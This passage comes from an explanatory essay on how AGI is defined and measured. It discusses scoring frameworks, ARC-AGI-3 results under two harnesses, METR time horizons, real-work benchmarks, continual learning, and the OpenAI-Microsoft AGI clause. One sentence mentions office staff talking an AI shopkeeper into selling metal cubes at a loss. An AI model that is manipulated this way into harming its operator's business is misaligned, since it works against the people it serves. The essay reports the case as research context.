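The project's page still listed no model newer than GPT-5 in August 2026. Anyone could score a newer model, because the framework describes tasks and doesn't rely on a fixed set of questions, but this also means two graders may reach different totals.

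The equal weights can also be disputed. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next should be called generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this concern. They write that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

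*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines scores so that strengths can't make up for gaps. On the working memory test, GPT-5 scored 100% for text, 0% for sound, 25% for images and 50% for combinations of these. The ordinary average is 43.8%. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is only 1.9%, and it would be zero except that the calculation apparently replaces the 0 with a tiny positive number. The geometric mean seems too harsh as a measure of usefulness, since a deaf person can do most jobs, but it is a reasonable way to find systems whose totals hide a serious gap.

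Another proposal, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), gives half the weight to sensing and moving:

$$G = 0.5 \cdot \bar{g}_{\text{cognitive}} + 0.5 \cdot g_{\text{sensorimotor}}$$

G is the system's generality, and the first term averages its scores on four kinds of reasoning. A model with perfect reasoning and no body would get half the maximum score, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' scale doesn't require a body. LAPITHS measures memory separately, so a model that fails to retain information could still get the maximum score for generality.

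### Profiles instead of totals

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, needs no weights because it doesn't combine scores into a total. It divides cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

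Testers would first give a system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that can't have been in its training data. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would plot a profile showing the percentage of people the system beat on each faculty, which might be 95% for reasoning and 10% for learning.

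A profile is a better design than a total, and the framework's human comparison is much clearer than "a well-educated adult". But the DeepMind researchers published no results for real systems, only three profiles of hypothetical ones. They say that good tests are largely missing for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Of these, learning matters most for telling a general system from a narrow one.

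### Do a model's scores rise together?

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number per person, called *g*, can summarise much of the difference in people's scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in AI models, using the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks.

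The method, principal component analysis, finds the single combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If k benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with each other, that combination accounts for this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With four benchmarks and a correlation of 0.9, the share is 92.5%. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would be 25%.

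Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which covered knowledge, science, coding and two kinds of mathematics. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation among them, compared with 40–60% in typical human tests. When Krakauer split the models by date and used four of the benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those after September 2024, when companies began to release models specialised in step-by-step reasoning. Krakauer sees this as a sign that specialised abilities are developing underneath the general factor.

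The decline might not be real. The later figure comes from only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the biggest factor would account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores were. Krakauer calls the statistical conclusions provisional. The high shares also have an ordinary explanation, since newer models are better at nearly everything and companies train them with known benchmarks in mind. An earlier study of 591 models, by Ilić and Gignac, found a share of 66%.

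Even a very strong general factor wouldn't show that the models were general. Chess engines of different strengths would probably rank similarly on openings, middlegames and endgames, but none of them could play draughts. The factor does support using one number to track progress on the benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes such an index, on which the record rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

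### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from the foundation behind Chollet's earlier puzzles, tests learning more directly. Each task is a small game on a coloured grid, and nobody tells the player the rules, controls or aim. For example, a player might discover that one key moves a small square, that walls stop it, and that a door opens only after the square has crossed a patch of the door's colour. The next level might add a second patch that undoes the first. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with how many people new to the game need, so pressing keys at random earns very little even if it eventually works.

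ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as a common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. They come closer than most tests to meeting the condition of changing methods, because a rule that worked on one level can fail on the next and the player has to notice. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's paper on the test.

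On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software between a model and a game. It describes the screen to the model, passes on the model's moves, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still consult. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the record of earlier play. A long game produces many screens, so good record-keeping probably explains much of the 37-point difference, though the two scores alone can't prove it.

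The lower figure is better for comparing Astra with another company's model, while the higher one better shows what the model and its software can do together. DeepMind's framework recommends testing whole systems, including their built-in tools, though it acknowledges that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

With the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This is strong evidence that such models can do more than repeat their training data. ARC Prize's president called it a "meaningful step change", but the foundation also said that saturating the benchmark doesn't prove AGI. The benchmark's games are closed and deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the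 same effect, and they have a definite way to win. A town council deciding what to do with an empty plot can't predict the effects of its choice as reliably and has no set definition of success.

### From short tests to long jobs

A game takes minutes, while many jobs take days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

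$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β (beta) sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

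A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks, which doesn't necessarily mean it can replace somebody for 12 hours. If β is 1, a value invented here for simplicity, the model would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and on 99% of tasks that take about seven minutes. Whether 50% is good enough depends on how easily someone can check the work.

The measurements are also less certain than their precision suggests. In February 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours (akimakimov, 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*), but a later correction to the method lowered it to about 12. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) use data up to 2025 to project that the horizon will double every seven months, but they say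 it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. More recent estimates show faster growth.

Two projects from 2025 tested AI models on real work, with results that seem to conflict. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) used 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, architectural drawings and small games. The best AI agent produced work that a client would accept on 2.5% of them. GDPval (Patwardhan et al., OpenAI) used assignments that professionals from 44 occupations wrote based on their own work. Other professionals compared the models' work with a human's without being told which was which, and rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's almost half the time.

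Much of the difference is in how the two studies divided up the work. A GDPval assignment comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, so a person has already turned a messy job into a defined task. A freelance project may take days and require several kinds of software, and one bad file can make the whole delivery useless. Both sets of results are old for this field. OpenAI reported that by the end of 2025 GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals on about 71% of GDPval assignments, and the models of late 2026 may do much better on freelance projects too. But a high score on defined tasks is weak evidence of how well a model would do a job in which somebody first has to define the tasks. The results were similar when AI systems managed shops and a café.

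### Learning on the job

*Continual learning* means acquiring and keeping new knowledge or skills during use, without retraining by engineers. GPT-5 scored zero on every part of long-term memory storage, which mostly measures this ability. The tests include following a user's corrections in later sessions without a reminder, and applying a new accounting format discussed earlier in the week.

Engineers work around the gap with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". One is to give the model more text at once, such as a firm's entire codebase or the history of a project. The model can use new facts while they remain in its input, but this is expensive and becomes impractical when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience. Another is to let the model search stored documents, which works well for looking up an address but less well for a skill that nobody has written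 down.

A model that spends a month answering complaints for a furniture shop could keep a file of lessons, such as that customers who mention a missing screw usually have the wrong bag of parts. Reading the file every morning would prevent many mistakes. A human assistant would also learn to sense which customers were about to give up, and might find it hard to write that down. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on to the network whose numbers keep adjusting to new experience while most of the model stays the same.

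Learning after release is difficult because training a network on new material can damage what it already does well, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model that learned from everyone it dealt with could also learn from liars, and the office staff who talked an AI shopkeeper into selling metal cubes at a loss would have had a lasting influence on it. Its makers would also have to keep testing the model after release because it would keep changing.

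AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the gaps in GPT-5's profile by whether closing them would take routine engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models, or a change as large as the transformer. Nobody can be sure which category continual learning belongs in until someone solves it. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score shows that it can learn quickly within a game, but not whether it would play any better a week later. GPT-5's score of zero doesn't answer that question for Astra either, since the two models came out more than a year apart.

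Under DeepMind's framework, however, a file of notes would count as memory if it works, because the framework is based on what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so.

If, after a month, the shop's model handled complaints as well as an experienced assistant, the owner would have little reason to care where it stored what it had learned.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that that year's models had the most important parts of AGI. As evidence, they noted that one model could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages, and take on a new kind of task from instructions or a few examples. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable but general-purpose.

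Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of only 27 out of 100, but this doesn't quite answer the argument that such systems are already general. ENIAC was a general-purpose computer, and it would also have scored badly on a list of everything a modern computer can do. The disagreement is over whether a system with wide but uneven abilities counts as general, and a low score is compatible with either answer.

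Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues made the stronger claim in *Nature* in February 2026 that, by reasonable standards, machines already have human-level general intelligence. Their evidence included a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They point out that we don't require people to know everything or avoid odd mistakes before we call them intelligent.

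Goldfeder and colleagues cite both claims as products of confusion over what AGI means. Against Chen and colleagues they use Wozniak's coffee test, which shows that language alone isn't enough and that people adapt well to a strange kitchen. This objection is fair only if AGI includes physical work as well as thinking. In Scientific American in 2024, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that a machine's exam score is weak evidence of what else it can do, much as Chollet argues about chess. ARC-AGI-3 partly meets this objection because its games are new to the model, but the Turing test result doesn't, because the conversations lasted only five minutes.

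OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the most prominent recent claim about AGI when he launched Astra. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), and he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that Brockman was predicting how people will look back on 2026, not making an official declaration. Bauschard thinks the public evidence shows large advances in computer use and rapid learning, but not superiority to humans at most economically valuable work, which is the standard in OpenAI's own Charter. Brockman's claim therefore needs either a different definition of AGI or better evidence about jobs.

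OpenAI's other statements don't settle the question. Three days after the launch, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that company executives considered AGI 80% complete and expected an internal system by the end of 2026. At the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) does not quote him as saying that AGI had arrived.

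### Who can declare it?

Until recently, a declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money, because its commercial rights would have ended when OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received licences to its "pre-AGI technologies". For years OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, as PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* explains, although the two companies reportedly also had the $100 billion profit test.

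In October 2025, OpenAI announced terms under which an independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). New terms announced on 27 April 2026 removed the need for this check (OpenAI, 2026).

| | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel verifies it | Nobody has to |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
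| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Until 2032, including models after AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. It says the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce AGI. Brockman confirmed in September that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

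If OpenAI had formally declared AGI at the Astra launch under the old terms, the panel would have had to examine the claim, with billions of dollars at stake. Under the current agreement, declaring AGI would not change what OpenAI owes Microsoft. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That is too sweeping, since some researchers still use the term carefully, but a company now has less to lose by using it loosely.

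A government could attach consequences to the word again, but it would need a definition, and Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the existing ones. A law could instead refer to particular abilities, such as finding security flaws or running for days without supervision, which regulators can test without deciding whether a system is generally intelligent.

### Is such a model still narrow?

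O'Neill and colleagues write that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow AI, though they cite no survey. They also define a narrow system as one that performs "a single narrow function", which fits ChatGPT poorly. In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra laid out circuit boards, wrote code for three-dimensional designs and built web applications, and a legal software firm praised its drafting. OpenAI and a business partner chose these examples, but the same model did each job without being rebuilt.

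By that standard, the leading models of 2026 are not narrow. They still depend on engineers to build lasting skills into them, which counts heavily against them under Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation. But it seems clearer to call them broad systems with little or no continual learning than to use "narrow" for both them and a chess engine.

The missing ability matters less when a model can write software. The bakery's program failed because its rule ignored term dates. In one session, a language model could examine the sales records, find that sales follow the school calendar, write a better rule and test it on last year's figures. The new program would keep working even if the model kept no memory of writing it. When sales changed again, someone or something would have to notice and start another session, and the model would need good notes to avoid repeating mistakes.
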